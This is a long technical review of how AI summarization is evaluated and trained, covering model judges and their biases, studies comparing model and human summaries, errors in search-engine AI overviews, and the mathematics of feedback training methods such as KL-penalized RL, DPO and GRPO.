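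Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, compared an earlier version of this leaderboard with people's labels for the ten models in FaithBench. Of the 45 pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order, a tau of 0.29. FaithJudge put only six in the wrong order, a tau of 0.73, though it was given human-marked errors for the same articles. Vectara has since changed both the articles and the checker, so the current ranking may be more accurate.

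### Position, length and authorship

Model judges can be influenced by things unrelated to quality, such as whether a summary comes first or last in a comparison. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between human and model summaries, and collected over 94,000 judgments. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same. The smaller judges tended to pick the first summary and the larger ones the last. This happened most when the two summaries were similar, as one would expect when a judge has little else to base its choice on.

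Swapping the order reveals this bias but requires running the judge twice. Other biases are harder to remove. Studies reviewed by Fang and colleagues found that judges prefer longer answers, overlook factual errors, can be swayed by adding a word such as "informative" to the text, and tend to prefer their own writing to that of other models.

This last bias doesn't appear in every test. Tamber and colleagues had three models use FaithJudge to count errors in their own and one another's responses. OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest errors in responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini ranked itself second, behind o3-mini. The human-marked examples may have made Gemini less likely to favour its own style.

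Fang and colleagues mainly studied whether judges favour model summaries over human ones. They measured how many words and phrases each model summary shared with the human summary of the same article, using an average of ROUGE and BLEU scores. To keep length from affecting the results, they used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100 words.

The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge chose the model summary more often as its overlap with the human one fell. Fang and colleagues describe this as a bias, but they didn't have people compare the summaries, so they can't show that the judges were wrong. About half of the human summaries were CNN/Daily Mail references, which are often poor. Many of the summaries with high overlap were rewordings of the human summary, so the two differed little.

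One result suggests the judges were responding to style. A judge with 12 billion parameters favoured summaries by a model with only 1 billion over those written by people, in much the same pattern as other judges. It would be surprising if such a small model consistently wrote better summaries, though the study doesn't rule this out.

### When the judge and the writer make the same mistake

A judge may misread a source in the same way as the model that wrote the summary. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, the summarizer mistook a request for a dance for a proposal of marriage. A judge trained on similar text might make the same mistake and approve the summary. Their agreement would not be evidence that the summary was right.

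Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of unsupported claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9% of those claims. If they miss exactly the same claims, adding the second judge still leaves 30% undetected.

Hobbs and Hinson's results fall between these extremes. When two of their models were both confident that a source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only a fifth of the claims. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0% and its strongest model alone scored 79.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

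To address the worry about shared blind spots, researchers can test judges on errors that people have found, as FaithBench and LLM-AggreFact do. Judges do far better than guessing on these benchmarks. But such tests can include only the errors that annotators noticed, and they are less independent when models help with the labelling, as in MSumBench. A judge that does well on older models' errors may do worse on newer models' errors, as o3-mini's two scores suggest.

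*Averaging Bias* shows that annotators can miss errors. The researchers looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models had all flagged the same sentence as unsupported. An annotator checked 78 of these sentences, from four datasets, and found that 61 were unsupported. A benchmark that uses the original labels penalizes a checker for catching these errors. Labelling each sentence separately would make such errors harder to overlook but would take annotators longer.

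## How model summaries compare with summaries written by people

Checkers and model judges still miss many errors, so researchers ask human raters to compare model summaries with ones written by people. In two studies from 2023, raters liked the model summaries at least as much as the human ones, but in a 2026 study with much stronger models, raters preferred the human ones.

### References that lost to most models

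Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 100 from XSum. They prompted all ten with five example articles and their reference summaries, and also tested OpenAI's six models without examples. For comparison, they included the fine-tuned models BRIO and Pegasus. Three crowd workers marked each summary as faithful (1) or not (0) and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

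The table shows average ratings for the best model, the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3, and for Pegasus and the references:

| Summaries | Faithfulness, CNN/Daily Mail | Coherence | Relevance | Faithfulness, XSum | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Best model, five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
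| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

The reference summaries scored lower than most of the systems on all three qualities. Their faithfulness on XSum was only 0.37, largely because the BBC opening sentences used as references add details.

Putting five of these references in the prompt lowered the best model's faithfulness on XSum from 0.97 to 0.77, although its coherence rose. The model probably copied the BBC writers' habit of adding details that aren't in the article, as fine-tuned models do. The examples had little effect on CNN/Daily Mail, where the references stay closer to the article.

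Bad references also affect ROUGE. Across the systems in the study, ROUGE-L's correlation (tau) with relevance on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.72, but its correlation with faithfulness on XSum was −0.27. Its correlation with coherence on XSum was still 0.71, and the XSum references were mostly coherent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those references with better summaries, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness became much more positive.

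Some of these systems were very bad, which helps explain why the correlation of 0.72 is higher than the weak ones in other studies. Average relevance on CNN/Daily Mail ranged from 1.84 to 4.60, so many pairs of systems were easy to rank. The fine-tuned models also still scored higher on ROUGE-L than the prompted ones, as Goyal and colleagues had found.

### Freelance writers against the best model

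A model can beat the reference summaries and still write worse than a person who is trying to write a good summary. Zhang and colleagues therefore hired six freelancers who had written blog posts or product descriptions. The freelancers summarized 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. They earned $4 per summary, and each took about 12 to 15 minutes to write.

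Crowd workers rated 100 of the freelancers' summaries on the same scales as before:

| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Best model, no examples | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| References | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The writers' summaries and the model's were close in quality, and both were much better than the reference summaries. To compare the two directly, six people each read 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which the model had written. The model tended to exceed its word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to get about 50. This made the average lengths almost equal, removing a length advantage that models had in several earlier studies.

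Overall, the six readers liked the two kinds of summary equally, but they rarely agreed on which summary in a pair was better. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.07. Zhang and colleagues report that each person had a stable preference, some for the model and others for the freelancers. Individual readers may therefore be happier with one kind even when the average shows no preference.

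The model copied more from the article than the freelancers did. About 92% of the words in its summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 81% for the freelancers, and its copied passages averaged 12 words, while theirs averaged two. The six readers judged the freelancers' summaries more informative only 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected the freelancers to fit in more facts by paraphrasing.

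One reader who had also written summaries for the study paraphrased a lot when writing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues find this intriguing, but it may be due to chance. A person with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven in about one in five sets of 100 pairs.

### "Summarization is (Almost) Dead"

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarizing single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarizing English news in Chinese. Each task used 50 texts published after the models' training data ended. For each task, two graduate students compared every pair of summaries of each text. The summaries came from the GPT models, one or two fine-tuned models, and a human writer.

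The students preferred the summaries from all three OpenAI models to the human ones on every task. They agreed moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Pu and colleagues also looked through 100 recent summarization papers and found that about 70% mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. The team considered most such work no longer necessary.

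But the researchers built their datasets in the same ways as the older ones. For single news articles, they took the human summaries from sites such as the Daily Mail. For the Chinese summaries, they ran the English ones through Google Translate and had a graduate student correct the result. The study therefore shows that the models beat reference summaries of this kind on new articles, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues found. It can't show how the models compare with a capable writer asked for a summary.

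In a second experiment, annotators counted the sentences with unsupported or false content in GPT-4's summaries and the human ones. Pu and colleagues also report what share of these errors added something from outside the source. The rest misstated the source, and their number follows from the reported shares:

| Task | All errors, GPT-4 | All errors, people | Misstatements, GPT-4 | Misstatements, people |
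|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 62 | 3 | 17 |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Dialogues | 5 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Code | 9 | 46 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 151 | 26 | 44 |

The human summaries had 3.5 times as many errors in total but only 1.7 times as many misstatements. On code, people misstated the source slightly less often than GPT-4, and most of their 46 errors were additions, meaning information that wasn't in the source. Some additions were probably true, since a programmer may explain what a piece of code is for even if that isn't stated in the code. Pu and colleagues defined errors to include additions even if they were true.

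People made many more misstatements than GPT-4 only when summarizing groups of articles. On the other four tasks combined, people made 27 and GPT-4 made 23.

### Stronger models, but a human lead

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports the opposite result for five models from 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, videos of conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 texts, three crowd workers read the five model summaries and one human summary in random order. They weren't told that a person had written one of the six. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then ranked all six.

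The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness (similar to coverage) and faithfulness. Summaries by GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones on coherence.

The human summaries scored higher on informativeness even though they were shorter relative to their sources, so length doesn't explain their lead. The choice of prompt also made little difference. In a smaller test with 120 texts, human summaries beat the models' on faithfulness 68% of the time when the models got the study's detailed instructions, 74% when they got a one-sentence request, and 65% when they first had to list the main claims and supporting evidence.

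The models might have seen the published human summaries during training, so the researchers had 81 people write 120 new ones without AI tools. With the new summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset, by 0.03 to 0.09 points. The researchers conclude that the models' earlier exposure to the published summaries had hidden part of the gap. The lead may instead have grown because the new writers followed the same instructions as the models, while the original writers had written for other purposes. With only 24 texts per dataset, such small changes could also be noise.

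The results for novels deserve some caution. The texts can exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, which would take most people several hours to read, and three raters for each of 300 texts meant 900 readings. Any raters who skimmed would have had trouble checking faithfulness, for the same reasons as with English novels.

The researchers also asked each model to write an abstract of their own paper, which no model could have seen in training. They marked eight errors in the five abstracts, most of them small. Claude's abstract named the wrong measure of agreement between raters and gave eight linguistic measures instead of seven. GPT's abstract named Claude as the model closest to people, but in the paper it was GPT.

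One of the marked errors is debatable, which shows that writers can find it hard to judge whether a summary of their own text is correct. Gemini's abstract stated that when models judge their own summaries, the scores rise mainly for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers corrected this to coherence and conciseness, but the largest average change in their own table is in faithfulness.

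### Why the studies disagree

Better models can't explain the conflict, since the newest ones did worst against people. The studies differ in several other ways:

| Study | Human summaries | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Website text | News articles | Models ahead |
| Zhang and colleagues | New, by freelancers | News articles | Even |
| Pu and colleagues | Mostly website text | News, dialogues, code | Models ahead |
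| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | Editors' synopses, official summaries, paper abstracts and others | Novels, papers, laws, talks, groups of news articles | People ahead |

The result of a comparison probably depends most on who wrote the human summaries. In Zhang and colleagues' two comparisons, which used the same model and datasets, the model clearly beat text taken from websites but tied with freelancers' summaries. Many of the human summaries in the 2026 study came from people who knew the material well. For the conference talks, the human summary was the abstract of the paper being presented, written by the researchers themselves. It is easier for a model to outperform a freelancer who has 15 minutes to summarize an unfamiliar news story.

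The human lead in the 2026 study was also larger for longer texts. The researchers divided the scientific papers into three equal groups by length. Model judges scored the human summaries 0.18 points higher on informativeness for the shortest papers and 0.54 points higher for the longest, and the lead on faithfulness rose from 0.26 to 0.57. Models scored slightly higher than people on coherence for short papers, but lower for long ones. Models may therefore match people on a short news article and still do worse on a long paper or a novel.

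*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues instead that fluent writing can hide missing content when raters give only one overall preference, and that scoring each quality separately exposes the problem. But the win rates of 66% to 90% come from overall rankings, so raters' overall verdicts also favoured the summaries written by people. Raters scored the separate qualities before ranking, though, which may have made them pay more attention to content. To test this, researchers would have to ask another group to rank the same summaries without scoring them first.

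The choice of raters could also have affected the result. The 2026 study gave 787 people an entry test and admitted only the 167 whose scores agreed well enough with those of an expert, with one expert per dataset. These raters agreed closely with one another, with alphas between 0.70 and 0.84, while Zhang and colleagues' readers hardly agreed on overall preference. Screening removes careless raters, but it also removes careful ones who value different things, so the results lean towards the tastes of five experts. Untrained readers might give more weight to how easily a summary reads.

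On one dataset, the result depends on whether true facts from outside the source count as errors. When the 2026 study's four claim-level checkers could use only the source, the human summaries of scientific papers scored 0.69 and the models' summaries scored between 0.72 and 0.75. These human summaries were news stories for general readers, and journalists often add background that the paper takes for granted. When the checkers could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models'. On the other four datasets, the human summaries led by about 0.06 even when the checkers used only the source, so the treatment of outside facts explains little of the human lead there.

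It explains more of Pu and colleagues' result, since 107 of the 151 errors in their human summaries were additions.

### Conclusions broader than the research

A summary can also distort a source by dropping its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted a summary's conclusion as general if it did any of the following:

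- described a whole category without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and didn't mention the doses or the 26 weeks. Each word has some basis in the trial, but a doctor could read the summary as much broader advice.

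Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a general conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same abstracts had one, with a plain request and with a request that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

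Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of something and then can't stop, but they haven't tested that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, helped more. At 0, the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by experts at NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

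The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" overstates the difference, because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a general conclusion, the odds would be 40 to 60, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a probability of about 76%, less than twice the experts' 40%. The figure also combines very different models, with odds ratios of about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which did best on abstracts, was not part of this comparison.

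Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are mild. A study reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and a summary stated that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many scientists would accept that wording. The researchers judged only whether conclusions went beyond the original, not whether the broader conclusions were justified. They tested models released up to early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But the comparison with summaries written by people is stronger than one with website text, because the writers were experts whose job was to summarize these articles for other doctors.

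### Errors in Google's search summaries

Most people now see model summaries in products such as Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the search results and reach more than two billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited.

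The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and 1.4% concerned something on which the pages conflicted. For example, one overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although according to a cited page the mission would only loop around the Moon.

About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random across the overviews, which averaged 13 claims each, only about 22% would have had none, so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in some of the overviews.

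Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, but the 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is probably still too high. Xu and colleagues could not collect social media posts, which many overviews cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between when Google wrote an overview and when the researchers saved the cited page. About 95% of health claims were supported, which is better than average.

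Oumi, an AI startup, found a similar pattern with a different test. About half of the Google AI overviews it checked contained claims that their sources didn't support, although roughly nine in ten gave the right answer. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), accuracy on Oumi's 4,326 searches rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. Google objected that some of the test's answers were wrong.

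These figures aren't error rates for summarizing a document, because Google's system also has to choose several pages, combine their information and answer a question, and it can draw on data such as live weather feeds. A claim may be correct even if it doesn't appear in the cited pages. Neither study had people write answers to the same searches, so the results don't show whether a person would have made fewer unsupported claims.

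## What imitation supplied and what feedback added

Imitation gives a summarizer a probability for every possible summary of a text. Feedback training then changes those probabilities, and the KL penalty discourages large changes. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible compromise between the two. For each summary:

- new probability = old probability × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Feedback can turn a summary's small probability into a large one, but a probability of zero after imitation stays zero.

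Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the formula from the training objective. Call the formula's probabilities π*. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(Z × π* ÷ π_start). The objective is the average of r − β log(π ÷ π_start), where π is the model in training. Substituting for r cancels π_start and leaves:

- objective = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

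Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the imitation model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a model trained by imitation writes summaries that are 50% good, 30% incomplete and 20% fabricated. The reward model scores these 1, 0 and −1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the three shares by e², 1 and e⁻² (7.39, 1 and 0.14), which gives 3.69, 0.30 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their total, 4.02, gives the new shares.

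The last column of the table shows the result if raters don't notice fabrications, so that the reward model scores them like good summaries.

| Kind of summary | After imitation | After feedback | After feedback that misses fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 92% | 68% |
| Incomplete | 30% | 7% | 5% |
| Fabricated | 20% | 1% | 27% |

Feedback nearly eliminates fabrications if raters catch them, but makes them more common than before if raters don't. The last column still has five good summaries for every two fabricated ones, as after imitation, because feedback multiplied both by the same number. Weakening the penalty to a β of 0.1 wouldn't help, because incomplete summaries would practically disappear and the rest would still be 71% good and 29% fabricated.

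Raters can make fabrications less common without catching every one. In this example, if they catch enough to bring the reward for fabrications down to 0, the share falls to about 5%. Fabrications become more common only if their reward is above about 0.8.

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, feedback amplified GPT-2's existing tendency to copy. Before feedback, the model began 10% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article. Raters favoured copied text, and after feedback the model began 78% of its summaries that way.

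### What models could do before feedback

If feedback mainly reweights, a model trained only by imitation should already be able to write good summaries, even if it often doesn't. One way to test this is to change how a program picks words from a trained model. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) compared random sampling, which draws each word according to its probability, with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial summaries at each step and extends them.

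On XSum, a fine-tuned BART scored 19 out of 100 for faithfulness with random sampling and 62 with beam search, according to an automatic checker. Both sets came from the same network, so BART could write much more faithful summaries than random sampling produced. Some of the gain may come from safer, more repetitive wording that easily scores well on automatic checks.

Prompting gives similar evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without instruction tuning did worse on coherence and relevance than a far smaller instruction-tuned model. Adding five example summaries to the prompt raised its coherence on CNN/Daily Mail from 2.65 to 3.95 and its relevance from 3.50 to 4.34, not far below the scores of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Like Pegasus's ten training pairs, five examples are too few to have taught the skill.

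Stiennon and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N selection, which only picks from what the imitation model writes. When the two methods reached the same average reward, raters judged their summaries similar in quality, although the researchers didn't publish the figures. Reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model to reach that reward, so part of that movement apparently brought no benefit.

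OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes human feedback as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI argues that the feedback stage had limited room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Compute is only a rough guide to how much a model learns, but the conclusion fits the other results.

### What the formula leaves out

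The formula describes a perfectly trained model. Ziegler and colleagues compared real models with this ideal on a simpler task, continuing a story in a cheerful tone, for which they knew the true reward. A significant gap remained after two million continuations, the length of their main experiments, but more training closed most of it. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its parameters.

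Reweighting can be drastic. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, at which an extra point of reward multiplies a summary's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Training that strong could produce a model that usually writes a kind of summary the imitation model almost never writes.

In practice, the model must first write such a summary. Suppose an excellent summary depends on five unusual word choices, each with a probability of 1%. The imitation model would write it once in ten billion attempts, while Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote only a million summaries in training. If each choice raises the reward by itself, training can make the choices common one at a time until the full combination appears often, but if only the full combination earns a reward, the model will almost certainly never write it during training.

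Long training can therefore produce summaries that the starting model would not have written in any realistic number of attempts. A developer might reasonably call this a new skill, although under the formula it is still reweighting, because the starting model gave those summaries a probability above zero.

The formula also treats each source text separately, so it can't predict how feedback on summaries of one text will affect summaries of another. Stiennon and colleagues' feedback on summaries of Reddit posts also improved their model's summaries of news articles, an effect that depends on how the network generalizes.

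### A test too expensive to run

The formula doesn't show whether feedback is a better use of raters' time than writing more summaries for a model to imitate. The best-known evidence that feedback is better comes from Stiennon and colleagues. Their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model beat the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. But both models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, and only the feedback model also benefited from thousands of hours of paid work.

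A fair test would have paid raters to spend the same time writing careful summaries for the supervised model, which the researchers couldn't afford.

Comparing the supervised model with the posters it imitated also limited its score. A model that wrote exactly like them would win about half the comparisons, so 43% is not far from what perfect imitation would achieve. The result therefore partly shows that the posters were poor writers to imitate.

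In OpenAI's later study of book summaries, comparing summaries of a short passage took 1.8 minutes and writing one took 6.5. At those rates, Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would take roughly 1,950 hours, in which people could have written about 18,000 summaries instead.

A model trained on 18,000 careful summaries might have been much better than the supervised model in the study. Pegasus did well on several datasets with only 1,000 examples. But the book study found that, after the first 5,000 to 10,000 written summaries, collecting comparisons improved the model more per hour than collecting more summaries. The fairer test would therefore probably have narrowed the gap between imitation and feedback without closing it.

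### How OpenAI trained the instruction-tuned GPT-3

In Goyal and colleagues' study, raters preferred text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to BRIO. The same model appears to be the one that matched the freelance writers in Zhang and colleagues' study.

These results may not be due to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of its instruction-tuned models describes training them with it, but according to a footnote, the models customers could use came from a "similar but slightly different training method".

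Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes how the training of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differed, citing OpenAI's index of its models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on highly rated model outputs, which had scored 7 out of 7 according to the index. Only the next version, text-davinci-003, learned by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that they inferred the training details from the models' names.

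So the model that matched the freelancers, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitation, though partly from earlier models' outputs that raters had scored highly. Reaching that standard apparently did not require reinforcement learning, at least as a final step. Reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly, because if OpenAI had used it to train any of those earlier models, text-davinci-002 would have copied some of its effects.

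Imitating selected outputs still depends on what raters notice. In the worked example, the model could learn to imitate only the summaries that raters consider good. If the raters catch fabrications, the model learns only from good summaries. If they miss them, 29% of its examples are fabricated, the same share that reinforcement learning with a weak penalty produces.

Zhang and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning mattered more than model size still holds. But their study can't separate the effect of the human-written examples from the effect of the ratings.

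### Learning directly from comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a summarizer on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the same formula. Solved for the reward, the formula gives:

- r = β log(π ÷ π_start) + β log Z

Z is the same for every summary of a given text, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. Putting this expression into the loss for training a reward model gives a loss for the summarizer itself:

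- loss = −log σ(β log(π ÷ π_start) for the preferred summary − β log(π ÷ π_start) for the other)

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.41.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same best solution. A reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it can't add information about what raters want. In practice, though, methods with a reward model usually work better, and the paper uses Reddit summaries to investigate why.

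In one experiment, researchers used the same fine-tuned model and human comparisons to train both a reward model and a summarizer, the latter by DPO. They then had a summarizer write 25 new summaries of each post. The reward model ranked these, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO. According to GPT-4o, training on the new pairs produced better summaries than training on the human comparisons, even with the same number of training steps. A round of new pairs also improved the model already trained on the human comparisons, without any further human judgments.

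GPT-4o's preference for those summaries might have reflected only their style, so the researchers also calculated the mathematical objective that both methods are supposed to optimize. The extra round improved that objective too.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts for the new summaries barely helped, so the benefit didn't come just from more text. The reward model also didn't need comparisons from a wide range of summarizers. The extra round still helped in an experiment where all the summaries came from a single model and GPT-4o chose the winners in place of people.

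Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, though they claim only that it has the least evidence against it. If judging is simpler, a network can learn to do it from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning only has to search for summarizers that do well by a simple standard. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one the summarizer's size. But Stiennon and colleagues had found that larger reward models agreed with raters slightly more often, so small ones may be good enough only for some uses.

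### Feedback from checkers and model judges

Researchers can also replace the raters with programs. Feedback is then cheaper and can target errors that people often miss, but it doesn't teach the summarizer to avoid errors that the program misses. Ye and colleagues built their method around faithfulness because people often give it too little weight when judging summaries overall, even when the instructions mention it.

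Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of a text, for example the two most probable ones that beam search finds.
2. Two checkers score both summaries. One measures how close each summary's meaning is to the source, and the other is a version of SummaC, which tests for entailment.
3. The program keeps the pair only if both checkers prefer the same summary.
4. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

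Because the summaries are similar, the model is less likely to learn a preference for a particular style or length. Requiring checkers to agree helps only if they make different mistakes, as with several model judges. If two checkers each independently pick the more faithful summary 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of the pairs and be right about 84% of those.

Ye and colleagues report more faithful summaries from four models, including BART and a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. BART, the smallest, performed comparably to the larger ones. But the team measured these gains with other automatic checkers and ChatGPT, which may overlook some of the same errors. Using a checker's score directly as the reward is also possible but harder to control. Ye and colleagues note that a 2023 study of this kind by Roit and colleagues needed a reward model as large as a language model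 to keep training stable.

Faithfulness alone would reward a summary that leaves out nearly everything. *SUMONE* (2026) instead rewards coverage, in a model that summarizes an AI agent's past work so that the agent can refer to it later. The program hides parts of the record, and a second model tries to reconstruct them with the help of the summary. A model judge scores recall, the share of the hidden content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision, the share of the reconstruction that is correct. The reward is:

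- reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

If λ is 0.5, a summary of half the maximum length that leads to a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.45. A summary of the maximum length that raises recall to 0.9 with the same precision gets only 1.30. This reward avoids asking the judge what is important, but it gives every hidden part equal weight. That may suit an agent that could need any detail later, but a news summary should leave most details out.

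*SUMONE* and *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* both train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several summaries of the same text, and the program calculates an advantage for each:

- advantage = (the summary's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes summaries with a positive advantage more probable. This removes the need for the extra network that Stiennon and colleagues used to predict the expected score.

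Rewards of 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 give almost the same advantages. So when all the summaries are about equally good, a judge's small, arbitrary preferences can influence training as strongly as real differences in quality.

Using a model as the judge can save a lot of money. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model to follow detailed instructions rather than to summarize, and used a judge model to score each response against about seven criteria. All the judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. *Autorubric* also tried a second judge on new responses, but the result was inconclusive.

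### Do models learn first what is easiest to check?

By 2020, models wrote Reddit summaries that raters preferred to the posters' own, while ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality, was no better than chance at choosing between the best models' summaries. This looks like a counterexample to one explanation for uneven progress in AI, which is that models first master the tasks that are easiest to check. A program can test whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct, so a model can learn from millions of attempts without anyone judging them.

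A defender of the explanation can reply that summarization always had a training signal that was easy to check, because a program can immediately check every token in next-word prediction. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned from 200 to 300 billion tokens in pretraining. Their 64,832 comparisons, at one bit each, amount to about 8 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 1,300-word text file. Imitation must have supplied nearly all of the models' information about language and the world, and the comparisons mostly added information about which of their possible summaries people liked.

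However, this reply stretches the meaning of "easy to check". Next-word prediction tests whether a model can reproduce a particular text, not whether a summary is good. If that counted as checking, almost anything people write about would be easy to check, including poetry and legal advice, and the explanation would no longer predict which skills come first.

A stronger reply is that people can check short summaries quickly. A rater needs only about a minute to reread a Reddit post, and a fairly small reward model can learn to predict which summary the rater will choose. On this view, summaries were easy for people to check in 2020, even though there was no good automatic score for them.

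This version does predict that models should do worse on summaries that take longer to check. Human writers do keep a larger lead on summaries of novels and long scientific papers, but long texts are also harder to summarize, so the pattern doesn't show that checking is the cause. A better test would use the same short texts throughout feedback training and track both the errors that raters usually notice and those they usually miss. If ease of checking is the cause, the errors raters notice should become rare, while those they miss should stay about as common, relative to good summaries, as they were after imitation.
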